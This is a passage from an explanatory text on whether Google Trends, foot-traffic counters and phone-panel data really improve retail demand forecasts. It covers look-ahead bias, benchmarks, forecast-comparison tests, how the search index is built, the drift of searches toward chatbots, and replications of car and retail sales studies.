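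Past values can also change between downloads. Econbrowser's *Big Data and Fake Forecasts* points out that the historical figures available now differ from those that forecasters could have seen. A backtest on today's download may therefore rely on numbers that did not exist at the time of the forecast, even if it uses only data for earlier dates.

Smoothing is another common source of look-ahead. A five-week average centred on week 9 includes weeks 10 and 11. Filling a gap with a straight line between the values on either side also uses later data, on a smaller scale. Schaer and colleagues filled gaps in their YouTube data this way, but social media shares still did not improve their forecasts.

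The most direct form of look-ahead is using signal values from after the forecast date. The clearest cases are the two unemployment studies mentioned earlier, by Barreira and by D'Amuri and Marcucci. Schaer and colleagues list several other studies in which they could not tell whether the forecaster treated future searches as known. One study reported significant improvements in forecasts four weeks ahead using five lags of searches, without explaining how it obtained the most recent values.

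In their slides *Forecasting demand with internet searches and (social media shares)*, Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2016) raise the same suspicion about Fantazzini and Toktamysova's forecasts of car sales up to 24 months ahead. That study found searches particularly helpful at longer horizons. If it used future searches, this finding is poor evidence that a long deliberation period makes searches more useful.

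### Weak benchmarks and how common these faults are

A useless signal can also seem to improve forecasts when a study lacks a good benchmark. Schaer and colleagues name four studies that reported no benchmark at all, and a fifth that partly lacked one. Another five compared only models that used online data, so they could show which model used the data best but not whether the data helped. In one study of fashion sales, the model beat the company's own forecast, but the study gave too little detail to show whether the company's forecast was any good.

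| Practice | Share of the 61 studies |
|---|---|
| Reported an improvement from online data | 95% |
| Held back data for testing | 93% |
| Moved the forecast date through the test period, or used cross-validation | 89% |
| Tested more than one series | 46% |
| Used a statistical test of the difference | 34% |
| Forecast more than one period ahead | 31% |
| Had adequate benchmarks | 18% |

Most of the studies tested on held-back data, so their main weakness was their choice of benchmarks. The 17 studies of financial markets, public health and the environment all reported improvements, but the reviewers judged that none had adequate benchmarks. Most studies included a version of their own model without the online data, but many left out the naive forecast and exponential smoothing. In some of the studies that included simple forecasts, those forecasts beat the study's own model in at least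 part of the test.

Some authors also drew favourable conclusions from mixed results. Bangwayo-Skeete and Skeete found that searches beat the benchmark for only a third of the tourist destinations they studied. They still recommended using searches because forecasts that included them were at least as accurate as the benchmark in 77% of cases. But a signal that adds nothing would also often do about as well as the benchmark.

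Later work on tourism is divided. According to *Tourism and Hospitality Forecasting With Big Data*, a systematic review, such data significantly improve accuracy, although the field lacks a theoretical foundation. Mikulić and Baumgärtner (2025), in *Google Trends and Baidu index data in tourism demand forecasting*, describe problems in recent studies from leading tourism journals. Yang, Fan and colleagues, in *Search query and tourism forecasting during the pandemic*, tested daily forecasts for 74 countries in 2020. They found no general evidence that Google Trends made the forecasts more accurate, though it helped in some countries. The year was unusual, but a result covering 74 countries is harder to dismiss than a favourable result for one resort.

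Pooling the results of many studies would help settle the matter. *A meta-analysis of international tourism demand forecasting and implications for practice* pools 65 studies from 1980 to 2011, but it compares types of forecasting model and does not address the value of search data. Schaer and colleagues say a meta-analysis of online data is very difficult as long as studies use such different benchmarks.

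### Two questions that studies often confuse

A matched comparison, such as one between an ARX model and the same model without the signal, tests whether the signal adds information. Finding out whether the whole forecasting system beats the best simple forecast requires a separate comparison. Studies often test one of these and draw conclusions about the other.

Search data can improve a forecasting model that still does worse than a forecast made without it. In Schaer and colleagues' experiment with video games, adding search data usually improved an autoregressive model, but the naive forecast was generally better than both versions. When they repeated Choi and Varian's forecasts of motor-vehicle sales, search data improved the original model, but exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality had the lowest error.

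A new system that uses searches, promotions and holidays might easily beat exponential smoothing even if the searches contribute nothing. A retailer can rely on that result when deciding whether to replace its forecasting system. To decide whether to pay for search data, it also needs to know how accurate the new system is without the searches.

A model that uses a signal can lose to exponential smoothing even if the signal is useful. Schaer and colleagues did not try adding outside variables to exponential smoothing or ARIMA, though they acknowledge that forecasters can. Choi and Varian advise adding the signal to the best model available, which tests both whether the signal adds information and whether it improves on the best forecast available without it.

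### A sound test, step by step

The shoe shop's owner could test search data as follows.

1. Start from the decision. For the shop's orders, the test should forecast weekly sales three weeks ahead.
2. Write down the search terms before looking at any results, or write down a rule for choosing them from earlier data.
3. Divide the sales history into three periods. Use the earliest to fit the models and the middle one to choose lags and settings. Leave the last alone until every choice is final.
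4. Move through the last period week by week, using only data that the shop would have had on each date. Repeat any scaling, smoothing and seasonal adjustment each time. If possible, save search data as they appear, since a later download may contain different values.
5. Each week, make one forecast with searches and one without. Both should use the same past sales, promotions, seasonal terms, fitting period and settings.
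6. Forecast the same weeks with the naive method, the seasonal naive method and exponential smoothing.
7. Compare the errors week by week, and calculate how large a difference luck could produce.
8. Run the whole procedure on a signal that should be useless, such as searches for an unrelated topic. Then add an artificial effect of known size to the sales data and check whether the test detects it.

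Step 5 is easy to get wrong. If the model with searches has to drop the first year because search data are missing, the model without them must drop it too. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of including that year's sales data. Both models must also get the same amount of tuning. If the owner tries 50 settings with searches and one without, some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

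### Whether the difference could be luck

The standard test for comparing two forecasts is the Diebold-Mariano test. For each period it takes the loss from the benchmark, such as its absolute or squared error, and subtracts the loss from the other forecast. It then compares the average difference $\bar d$ with its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, and $\hat V$ measures how much the differences vary, with an adjustment for correlation between neighbouring periods. Forecasts three weeks ahead need this adjustment because the periods they cover overlap. If sales jump unexpectedly in week 11 and stay high, the forecasts for weeks 11, 12 and 13 will all be too low. In a large sample, a test statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

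In the shoe shop's four-week example, searches reduced the MAE from 15 pairs to 12. The weekly reductions in error were 2, 0, 0 and 10 pairs, with an average of 3 and a standard error of about 2.4. Dividing the average by the standard error gives a test value of about 1.3, so the 20% improvement could easily be luck. Four weeks are also far too few for the test to be reliable.

Detecting a small gain takes a lot of data. In an earlier example, searches could cut the shoe shop's typical error by 2.2%. Even if the owner knew the right coefficient, the test statistic would have an even chance of reaching 1.96 only after about 340 weekly forecasts, or six and a half years. Most shops could never confirm a gain of that size from one product's sales.

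When one model contains the other, as an ARX model contains the plain autoregressive model, estimating a coefficient for a useless signal should make the larger model slightly worse on average. The Diebold-Mariano test can therefore miss an informative signal.

The Clark-West test corrects for this cost. For each period it calculates

$$f_t = (y_t-\hat y_{1,t})^2 - \left[(y_t-\hat y_{2,t})^2 - (\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2\right]$$

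where $y_t$ is demand, $\hat y_{1,t}$ is the forecast without the signal and $\hat y_{2,t}$ is the forecast with it. The last term, the squared gap between the two forecasts, offsets the error that estimation adds. If the average of $f_t$ is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, the signal passes at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because it looks only for evidence that the signal helps.

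A forecast can pass the Clark-West test without being more accurate. The shoe shop's four weekly lags of searches contained real information but raised the squared error by about 3%. With enough data, the Clark-West test would detect that information, while the Diebold-Mariano test would show that the forecast without searches was more accurate. In that case, the owner should leave the searches out for now.

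Bulut's study of exchange rates had a similar conflict. No model with search volumes had a lower squared error than the naive forecast, yet the search models did significantly better on a statistical test. Schaer and colleagues suggest that the distribution of the errors may explain this. A correction like the one in the Clark-West test can also produce such a result. Bulut still concluded that search volumes were useful, but a manager choosing between the forecasts would have done better with the naive one.

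Neither test detects look-ahead or corrects for a search through many keywords. A model that uses next month's searches may pass both.

### An example: patents and searches for AI

*SignalAudit-QD* (Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that follows most of these steps, with search interest as the quantity to forecast and patents as the outside signal. The researchers used the past popularity of 20 AI-related search terms in the US, such as "facial recognition", to forecast each term's Google Trends value one month ahead. They then checked whether adding monthly data on newly published AI patents improved the forecasts.

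The researchers made 960 forecasts, one for each term in each of the 48 months from 2020 to 2023. The models with and without patents used the same months, search history, seasonal terms and settings. Adding patents raised the MAE by 0.0012 points on the 0 to 100 scale, with a 95% interval from −0.0363 to +0.0387. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the monthly results in three-month blocks, which allows for correlation between neighbouring months.

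The interval includes both a gain and a loss of slightly more than 1% of the naive forecast's MAE (1% is about 0.03 points), so the result doesn't show that patents have no effect.

Their results also show how a system can beat a simple forecast without the signal's help. One version with patents had an MAE of 2.948, slightly better than the naive forecast's 2.953. In this version, the strength of coefficient shrinkage was selected automatically. When the researchers kept that setting but removed the patents, the MAE fell to 2.943. The small advantage therefore came from the setting, and the patents made the result slightly worse.

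The researchers also checked the test for timing errors. One check delayed the patent data, but an earlier version of it moved the end of the series to the beginning, which put later patents into earlier months. Patents then appeared to make the forecasts worse, until the researchers corrected the error. They also gave a model patent data from the month it was forecasting, which no real forecaster would have had, and still found no clear improvement. Publication delays are therefore unlikely to be the only reason that patents did not help.

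One timing problem remained because the researchers collected the search and patent data in 2026, long after the months they were forecasting. The values may therefore differ from those available at the time. When they downloaded the search data in April and again in August, only about 60% of the values were identical. The estimated effect of patents hardly changed, at +0.0014 with the August data.

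Finally, they planted artificial signals to find out how large an effect the test could detect. They raised or lowered the search figures according to recent growth in patents, at four strengths, and reran the comparison each time. The test detected only the strongest signal, which moved search interest by 2 points for each standard deviation of patent growth. Adding patents then reduced the MAE by 0.073 points, or roughly 2%. The test missed effects half that size or smaller, even with 960 forecasts.

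## What search indexes and people counters measure

People's past searches cannot have changed between Rafe and colleagues' two downloads, so the differences came from how Google produces the data. Phone-based counts of store visits can likewise fall because the data company is tracking fewer phones, even if just as many people visit. Forecasters who use these signals need to know how companies produce them, because a change in measurement can look like a change in demand.

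### How a Google Trends number is made

Google bases a Google Trends number on a search term's share of a random sample of all searches. It uses a sample because the full records would take too long to process. According to Google's FAQ on the data, it excludes repeated searches by the same person over a short time, searches with apostrophes or other special characters, and searches that its own AI products run in the background.

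Google then scales the shares to their peak. Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026), in *From Search to GenAI Queries*, give a formula for the index, which for one term in one region is

$$x_t = 100 \times \frac{n_t/N_t}{\max_s\,(n_s/N_s)}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of searches for the term in week $t$, and $N_t$ is the total number of searches that week. The denominator is the term's highest share of searches in any week $s$ of the requested period. Google rounds the result to a whole number.

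Suppose the running-shoe shop's owner looks up "running shoes" after week 4 and again after week 5. The counts below are invented.

| Week | Searches for "running shoes" | All searches | Share | Index after week 4 | Index after week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.020% | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,000,000 | 0.030% | 75 | 38 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.040% | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 420 | 1,200,000 | 0.035% | 88 | 44 |
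| 5 | 800 | 1,000,000 | 0.080% | | 100 |

The index fell in week 4 even though searches for running shoes rose, because other searches rose faster. An election could cause such a rise in other searches.

In week 5 a television programme about marathons pushed searches to twice their previous peak, so every earlier index value halved. Downloading the whole series again and refitting the model fixes this, but an owner who just adds the new value to the old file gets 50, 75, 100, 88, 100, which makes week 5 look no busier than week 3.

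A very high peak also hides differences between the other weeks, because the index is rounded to whole numbers. If the programme had made searches 45 times as common as in week 3, the first four weeks would be 1, 2, 2 and 2.

Mismatched calendars can cause smaller errors. Google's weeks start on Sunday, so a shop whose sales weeks start on Monday has to shift them to match. For charts covering 30 days or more, Google's days follow Coordinated Universal Time, so in Los Angeles each day ends at 4 or 5 in the afternoon, and a search on Monday evening counts as Tuesday's.

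The owner also has to choose between a search term and a topic. The term "running shoes" covers searches that contain both words, in any order. A topic also covers misspellings, synonyms and other languages. Schaer and colleagues found that topics typically correlated better with video game sales. Neither option separates buyers from people who are curious after a news story. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) describe this problem for searches about symptoms in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*.

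### Why rare terms are noisier

If a random sample contains about $k$ searches for a term, chance alone makes the count vary by a fraction of roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. That is 5% for a term with 400 searches in the weekly sample and 20% for one with 25.

Suppose interest in trail-running shoes is constant, and Google's sample contains an average of 25 searches for them a week. In about a third of weeks, the sample will contain fewer than 20 or more than 30. The highest week of the year will probably have about 36, and Google will set that week to 100. A typical week will then have an index of about 70, so the chart will appear to show a burst of interest that never happened. In another sample, a different week would probably be the highest, and its count would change the index of every other week.

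Google's privacy protections make data on rare search terms even harder to use. Google reports a zero when searches fall below an undisclosed threshold, so a zero does not necessarily mean that nobody searched for the term. It also adds random noise to the data and warns that one-off spikes in rarely searched terms may not reflect real searches.

These problems affect most local data. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, collected 28,580 weekly series for flu-related terms across the US and its states. All but 814 of them, about 97%, had zeros in more than 30% of weeks. Even national data can be sparse. Rafe and colleagues used 20 AI-related terms for the whole US, and eight of them had zeros in at least half the months before the test began. A shop that serves one town can expect mostly zeros for a single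 model of shoe.

### Differences between downloads

Google stores the answer to each request for 24 hours, so the owner gets the same values if he or she repeats a request that day. Google draws a new sample at midnight UTC, and the values can change.

Studies disagree on how much search index values vary between downloads. Schaer and colleagues cite work on car sales by Carrière-Swallow and Labbé, who repeated the same request over 50 days and found a standard deviation of more than 15%. D'Amuri and Marcucci, who studied US unemployment, found that correlations between downloads from different days never fell below 0.99.

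Both findings can be right. Searches about jobs in the US are very common, so their samples are large. Correlation also depends on the size of the noise relative to the swings in the series, so two downloads of a series with large swings can be highly correlated even if individual values differ noticeably.

A correlation of 0.99 means that about 1% of the variance in each download is noise. In the earlier shoe shop example, that much noise would lower the possible reduction in forecast error from 2.2% to about 2.1%, while 10% noise would lower it to 1.4%. Sampling noise is therefore a minor problem for popular national terms but can remove much of the benefit for rare ones.

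Sampling can change a study's results. Li (2016) repeated one of Choi and Varian's experiments with newly downloaded data and got different forecasts. Barreira and colleagues blamed sampling for some of the inconsistencies in their nowcasts.

### Changes in how Google collects the data

Google has also changed its methods. Notes on its charts mark improvements in 2011, 2016 and 2022 to how it collects data or assigns searches to places. Djorno and colleagues cite a study by Myburgh, which found that search volumes were higher after Google changed its sampling in January 2022 and could not be compared directly with earlier volumes.

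Suppose such a change raises the shop's index by 10% from January. For the next twelve months, every comparison with the year before overstates interest by 10%. The owner could add a term to the model for the date of the change, but first has to notice the change and then needs months of new data to estimate the term.

Djorno and colleagues downloaded weekly search data for the same 161 terms in 52 places every two weeks. The share of values that were zero rose from 64% on 11 February 2024 to 84% two weeks later and 87% by 21 April. The researchers describe this as a 40% rise, although the shares in their table imply a rise of 31% to 36%. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the share of zeros roughly doubled.

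Their series go back to 2004, so two more weeks of data could not have caused such a jump. Values that were positive in one download must have become zero in the next. A model fitted in January 2024 would have used historical data that Google no longer supplied in March. Djorno and colleagues suspect that Google changed its algorithm, and the zeros were still there when they wrote.

### Repairs and their limits

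The simplest way to reduce sampling noise is to average several downloads. D'Amuri and Marcucci averaged 24, which would cut the noise in the trail-shoe series from 20% to about 4% if the samples were independent. But because Google repeats the same result for 24 hours, collecting them from two internet addresses took 12 days, which is too long for an owner who needs last week's searches to place an order on Monday morning.

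It is safer for the owner to save the first download of every week and fit the model to those, since they contain the same amount of noise as the value the forecast will use. A model fitted to averages of many downloads for older weeks would give searches too much weight when applied to a single, noisier download for the latest week.

Averaging does little for terms with many zeros. Combining terms works better, because Google then applies its privacy threshold to their total. In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had zeros in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks. When Djorno and colleagues requested all three as one combined search, 40% of weeks were zero. Adding up the three separate series after downloading them left zeros in 60% of weeks, because Google had already removed the small values. However, a combined series no longer shows searches for each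 product separately.

Smoothing can also reduce noise. However, Djorno and colleagues point to two studies that smoothed search data using later weeks and reported better forecasts, so at least part of those gains may come from data that forecasters would not have had at the time. Averaging only the latest four weeks avoids this problem but reacts about a week and a half late. For an order three weeks ahead, that delay uses up half of any warning the searches might give. Djorno and colleagues instead fitted smooth curves to past weeks only, and the section on hospital demand covers whether this improved forecasts.

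Google provides weekly values only for periods of up to five years, so a longer history requires joining several downloads. Suppose two downloads share the year 2020, when the index averages 40 in the earlier one and 80 in the later one. The forecaster halves the values in the later download and then joins the two. If noise makes one of those averages 5% too high, every value on one side of the join is wrong by about 5%, and each further join can add another error.

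An anchor term, included in each request, puts separate requests on the same scale. If the anchor "umbrella" has the same peak in two requests, and "running shoes" peaks at 40 in one while "trail shoes" peaks at 10 in the other, the peak for running shoes is four times as high. Rafe and colleagues describe a tool, G-TAB, that uses a bank of such anchors. Comparing a rare term with an anchor of similar popularity also keeps rounding from hiding changes in the term's popularity. Anchors help most when one model covers many products, but they do not remove sampling noise.

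In July 2025 Google announced a test version of the Google Trends API, which lets programs request the data automatically (Google, 2025). It uses the same scale for every request, so the shop could add each new week to its file without changing the old ones. The values still measure relative interest, not numbers of searches, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they are free of sampling noise.

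The API covers only the last 1,800 days, so the owner has about five Christmases from which to estimate the seasonal pattern. Its data stop two days before the request, so Sunday's searches are missing on Monday morning. In August 2026, Google was still asking developers to apply to test the API, and Rijo (2026) found no published price or date for a general release in *Explaining Google Trends*. Pytrends, an unofficial program that many people had used to download the data, was archived in April 2025.

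### Questions that move to chatbots

Google Trends measures Google searches, so it may miss someone who asks a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet and then buys a pair. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). In November it put ChatGPT's search volume at one-fifth of Google's, counting only requests for which ChatGPT searches the web.

The index measures each term's share of searches, so it would not change if people made 20% fewer searches of every kind. A shift to chatbots changes the index only if some kinds of search move there faster than others.

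If all searches fall by 10% and searches for running shoes fall by 30%, the index drops from 50 to about 39, even if the shop sells as many shoes as before. The invented model from earlier, which adds 0.2 pairs for each index point, would then forecast 42 pairs instead of 44. Refitting the model would eventually correct this, but if the decline continued, the estimated coefficient would always be somewhat out of date.

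The shift from traditional to AI-based search appears to vary by type of search. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) cites a study by Padilla and colleagues in which people who adopted AI-based search made over 20% fewer traditional searches, with the largest falls in questions and searches for information.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 45,386 US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household started using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell. By weeks 20 to 30, searches were down by about 39% of their earlier average, compared with households that had not yet started using ChatGPT. But households chose when to start, so something else may have changed at the same time.

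Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Conventional searches showed no detectable overall change among existing users who gained access, compared with people who had used Google's Gemini. Households that had searched little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. Searches leading to the websites of brands that sell online also appeared to fall, though the evidence was weaker. These searches matter more to a retailer than the total.

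These changes were probably small in the national totals. At most 7.9% of active households used ChatGPT in any month. If all these households had previously searched as much as everyone else and then cut their searches by 39%, total searches would have fallen by about 3%. The data end in July 2025 and leave out phones, so the effect may be much larger now.

Ben-Zion and colleagues compared searches for physics topics in more than 20 countries between the academic years ending in 2023 and 2025. The search index fell for most topics, and it fell much more in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones. The index measures a share of searches, so a fall could mean that other searches grew. But views of Wikipedia's physics pages also fell, which makes a real decline more likely. The study did not observe anyone switching to a chatbot, so the link to AI is an inference.

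Peaks in physics searches still followed the academic year. But a forecasting model that compares each week with the same week a year earlier would treat the lower level of searches as falling interest, even though a correlation over the whole period might still be strong.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 people in the US and found that AI summaries at the top of Google's own results were associated with fewer clicks and more sessions ending at that point. The original search still counts in Google Trends, but if the summary answers the question, a person comparing shoes may not make the two or three further searches they once would have. Google excludes the searches its AI Mode runs in the background, but its FAQ does not specify whether it counts the question a person types there.

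The move to chatbots could also mean that searches give less warning of sales. If people ask a chatbot which shoes to buy and use Google only to find a shop, the remaining searches will track sales closely but come too late for an order placed three weeks ahead. None of these studies measured the effect on demand forecasts, and no published test seems to have done so. Backtests that end before 2023 are little help in estimating it, because hardly anyone used chatbots to choose products then.

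### Counters in streets and shops

A pedestrian counter is often a laser device mounted on the front of a building. It sends beams across the street and registers each person who interrupts them. It can miss someone who walks close behind another person, and a parked van can block the beams. It also counts a person twice if they walk past and come back.

Door counters detect people with a beam or an overhead camera at the entrance. Depending on the equipment, they may also count staff, couriers and children. A family of four that buys one pair of shoes counts as four visitors, so the share of visitors who buy appears to fall at weekends, when families shop together.

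Counting errors harm a forecast mainly when they vary. If a counter misses a tenth of visitors every day, the model gives slightly more weight to each recorded visitor, and the forecast is unchanged. But a beam counter that records several people in a crowd as one misses the largest share of visitors on the busiest days, which are the days the owner most needs to forecast. Similarly, if the shop opens a second entrance without a counter, recorded visits fall while sales do not.

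Wi-Fi sensors in shops count phones by recording probe requests, the short signals a phone sends when searching for a network. The sensors miss people who have no phone or have Wi-Fi switched off, and they can pick up phones in the flat upstairs or on a passing bus. Many phones also change the identifier they send, so one person can be counted several times. A software update that makes phones change identifiers more often could suddenly raise the count.

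*Identify Optimal Pedestrian Flow Forecasting Methods in Great Britain Retail Areas* (2025) used a network of more than 1,000 of these sensors. Power cuts and damage left gaps at most locations, and a technical fault removed some dates in September and October 2019 altogether. After the researchers dropped those with too much missing data, 314 locations remained.

To check the sensors, the researchers compared their counts with passenger numbers at London Underground stations less than a kilometre away. The median correlation across 88 retail areas was above 0.8. However, the station figures describe a typical autumn day, so the comparison mainly shows that streets and stations are busy at the same hours. It doesn't show whether the sensors accurately measure changes in foot traffic from week to week, which a forecast of weekly sales needs.

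The sensors detected large changes in foot traffic. One near the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2018 recorded more than 1,500 people an hour from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m., instead of the usual Monday peaks at rush hour and lunchtime.

### Phone panels

Many estimates of store visits come from phone panels, which are samples of mobile phones whose users have agreed to share their locations through apps. These panels cover millions of places without any equipment on site. The panel of the US company Advan draws on about 1,000 apps and 35 million phones, according to *Exploring Economic Sectoral Dynamics Through High-resolution Mobility Data* (Leslie, Amiri and Züfle, 2025). Advan infers where each phone's owner lives from the phone's location at night over six weeks, and counts the phone's visits to shops, restaurants and other places.

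The set of phones in a panel changes constantly as people install apps, delete them or switch off location sharing. *Spatial and Temporal Characterization of Activity in Public Space, 2019–2020* notes that nobody outside SafeGraph, another US supplier, knows how a phone enters its panel.

*Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) measures the number of phones in SafeGraph's panel as a share of the US population for every month from 2018 to 2022. The share averaged 7.5%, but it reached 13.4% in May 2022 and fell to 4.9% in July, possibly because SafeGraph lost a data supplier.

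If 1,000 people had visited the shoe shop in each of those months, the panel would have recorded about 134 of them in May and 49 in July, an apparent fall of 63%. Dividing each count by that month's sampling rate brings both estimates back to about 1,000, but the July estimate is less reliable because chance alone would make it vary by about 14%, compared with about 8% in May.

The correction also assumes that the phones that left the panel were like those that stayed. If the lost supplier ran a fitness app, visits to a running-shoe shop would appear to fall sharply even after the correction. Li and colleagues found one lasting shift of this kind, in late 2019, when the panel went from including too few people in rural areas to including too many. If a chain had both rural and urban shops, the rural ones would have seemed to gain customers at the expense of the urban ones.

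The size of the panel matched the population well across counties but less well in small neighbourhoods, where most shops find their customers. Hispanic people, poorer households and people with less education were often underrepresented. Differences by age were small, but Li and colleagues had to assume that the phones in each neighbourhood belonged to a typical mix of its residents, so their method could not detect whether the panel missed older people within every neighbourhood. Coston and colleagues compared SafeGraph's counts of visits to polling places with voter records in North Carolina and found that SafeGraph undercounted older and non-white voters.

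Privacy rules distort small numbers here too. When SafeGraph reports how many visitors came to a place from each neighbourhood, it leaves out neighbourhoods with a single visitor and shows two, three or four visitors as four. The published figures for 20 visitors to the shoe shop would therefore add up to zero if each came from a different neighbourhood, and to 40 if two came from each of ten neighbourhoods. A visit can also last little more than a minute, according to *Multiscale dynamic human mobility flow dataset in the U.S*.

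Leslie and colleagues compared Advan's figures with official visitor counts for ten popular US national park sites and found a correlation of 0.875. Both series peak in summer and fell sharply at the start of the pandemic, so a high correlation was likely even if Advan's figures missed most smaller changes.

Their own data show how hard those changes can be to interpret. Places in farming, forestry and fishing had an average of 252 visitors in the second week of January 2019 and 80 in the last week of 2022. A single place had 117,400 of the 199,342 visitors in the earlier week, while the busiest place in the later week had 7,336. The figures alone don't show whether people stopped going to the place with 117,400 visitors, the panel no longer included them, or someone corrected an error in the list of places.

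Researchers and small firms may also lose access to a panel. SafeGraph gave academics free data early in the pandemic but later ended public access. Advan sells similar data by subscription but combines phone records slightly differently. A forecaster who had fitted a model to SafeGraph's figures would therefore have to pay for the replacement and re-estimate the link between visits and sales.

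## Tests of search data on market-wide demand

People search about whole markets, such as cars or holidays, so often that Google's samples are large and zeros are rare. This makes whole markets a favourable case for search data. Their sales figures are also often public, so researchers can repeat each other's tests. When researchers repeated the best-known test, on US sales of motor vehicles and parts, search data appeared much less useful than in the original.

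### US motor vehicles and parts

The US Census Bureau publishes dealers' monthly sales of motor vehicles and parts about two weeks after the month ends. Varian and Choi estimated each month's figure from June 2005 to July 2011. Their benchmark was a regression on sales one month and twelve months earlier. They then added Google's indexes for two search categories, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance", from the first week of the month they were estimating.

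Schaer and colleagues repeated Varian and Choi's test and added three standard forecasts that use no searches. They found that adding the searches cut the MAPE from 6.34% to 5.67%, a fall of about 11%, and from 8.87% to 6.97%, a fall of 21%, in the recession from December 2007 to June 2009. Varian and Choi's own figures, which measure errors in the logarithm of sales, are almost identical.

| Forecast | MAPE, June 2005 to July 2011 | MAPE, recession only |
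|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 6.34% | 8.87% |
| Autoregressive model with searches | 5.67% | 6.97% |
| Naive forecast | 6.88% | 5.87% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 6.70% | 5.75% |
| Holt-Winters smoothing | 4.37% | 4.84% |

The matched comparison in the first two rows suggests that the searches contained information that this model could not get from past sales. But Holt-Winters smoothing, which follows the trend and the season, did better. Its error was 23% lower than that of the model with searches, and 31% lower in the recession. An analyst choosing among these five forecasts would pick Holt-Winters and would not need the search data.

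None of the five forecasts differed significantly from the others at the 95% level. The tests that Schaer and colleagues used compare only the methods' ranks, not the size of their errors, so they can miss a real difference. Still, both the gain from searches and the advantage of Holt-Winters remain uncertain.

About three-quarters of the improvement from searches came in the 19 months of recession, when even the naive forecast did better than the model with searches. In the other 55 months, adding searches lowered the MAPE only from about 5.5% to 5.2%.

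The benchmark autoregressive model probably did badly in the recession because it relied on sales from a year earlier. Suppose monthly sales have been steady at 100, then drop to 70 and stay there. With Varian and Choi's estimated weights, the model forecasts about 80 for the following month, because the previous year's higher sales raise the forecast. The naive forecast is 70, which is correct. Searches for trucks also fell, so adding them to the model partly corrected an error that simpler methods did not make.

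Searches might have improved Holt-Winters smoothing as well, but neither test tried adding them to it.

Adding searches also improved the forecasts less than the fit to past data suggested. The regression explained 72% of the variance in sales without searches and 82% with them, so searches reduced the unexplained variance by about 35%. That should cut the typical error by about 20%, but the average error fell by only roughly half as much. The first forecasts used only 17 months of data, so errors in the estimated coefficients probably explain part of the shortfall.

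Varian and Choi also chose the two search categories after "a little experimentation" with data from the whole period, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have done. One coefficient is also odd, since more searches for car insurance were associated with lower sales, although car buyers usually have to buy insurance.

This test was a nowcast. The model needs the previous month's sales, which come out around the middle of the month, so an analyst could make the estimate about four weeks before the official figure came out.

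### Retail sales in France and Russia

The monthly retail survey of the Banque de France, the French central bank, includes online sales, but the trade federation that collects those figures delivers them too late for the first publication. The bank had been filling the gap with nowcasts from SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA. *Use of Google Trends Data in Banque de France Monthly Retail Trade* (Robin, 2018) tested whether data on searches for retailers, brands and products would improve these nowcasts.

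This test comes closer than the car test to measuring whether searches improve on a good benchmark, because Robin gave the search model the SARIMA forecast as one of its inputs. Robin then used a form of the lasso to choose which search series to add. The test covered February 2015 to February 2018, and each month's model used only earlier sales data.

For total online sales, the typical error fell 4%, from 5.0 index points with SARIMA to 4.8 with searches, but the difference was not statistically significant. Robin repeated the exercise 30 times to allow for Google's sampling, and the error had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across repetitions, twice the 0.2-point improvement. A bank that downloaded the data on a different day could easily have found no improvement.

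Results for individual types of product were mixed.

| Online sales of | Typical error, SARIMA | Typical error, with searches |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 13.6 | 13.2 |
| Furniture | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Household appliances | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Consumer electronics | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| Clothing | 9.2 | 9.8 |

Adding search data improved the forecasts for three of the five product types and worsened them for the other two. On average, the errors were slightly larger with search data. For shoes, electronics and household appliances, the bank's own survey of sales in physical shops was a better signal than searches.

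Robin's results also show how estimating many coefficients from a short history weakens forecasts. For total sales, the search model used almost nine search series on average, with between 36 and 72 months of data. It fitted past sales 21% better than SARIMA but forecast only 4% better. A larger model, which could choose from both the searches and the shop survey, fitted past sales best, with an error of 2.3 points, but its error on new data was 5.5 points, worse than SARIMA's.

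Online retail also changes quickly, so a list of search terms goes out of date. After the shoe retailer Zalando opened in France in December 2010, its search index rose from 1 to 19 within two months. Searches for GrosBill, an electronics retailer, dwindled as it lost customers to competitors. Robin notes that shoppers who use a retailer's app may not search on Google.

A Russian test reached a more positive conclusion. Zubarev and Golovanova (2021), in *Использование Google Trends для прогнозирования* ("Using Google Trends for Forecasting"), studied monthly food and non-food retail sales from January 2015 to February 2021. They built regressions from past sales, consumer confidence, the oil price, the exchange rate and stock-market volatility, and kept the ten that fitted best for each type of retail. They then added one or two Google search categories at a time, choosing from 7 for food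 and 25 for other goods. They counted a combination as an improvement if it fitted better and had a lower MAE in the test period.

In the nowcasts, 80 combinations passed for food and 206 for non-food goods. For non-food goods, there are 325 ways to choose one or two of the 25 categories, which makes 3,250 combinations across the ten regressions. If Zubarev and Golovanova tried them all, only about 6% passed. For food, 80 out of 280 passed, or 29%.

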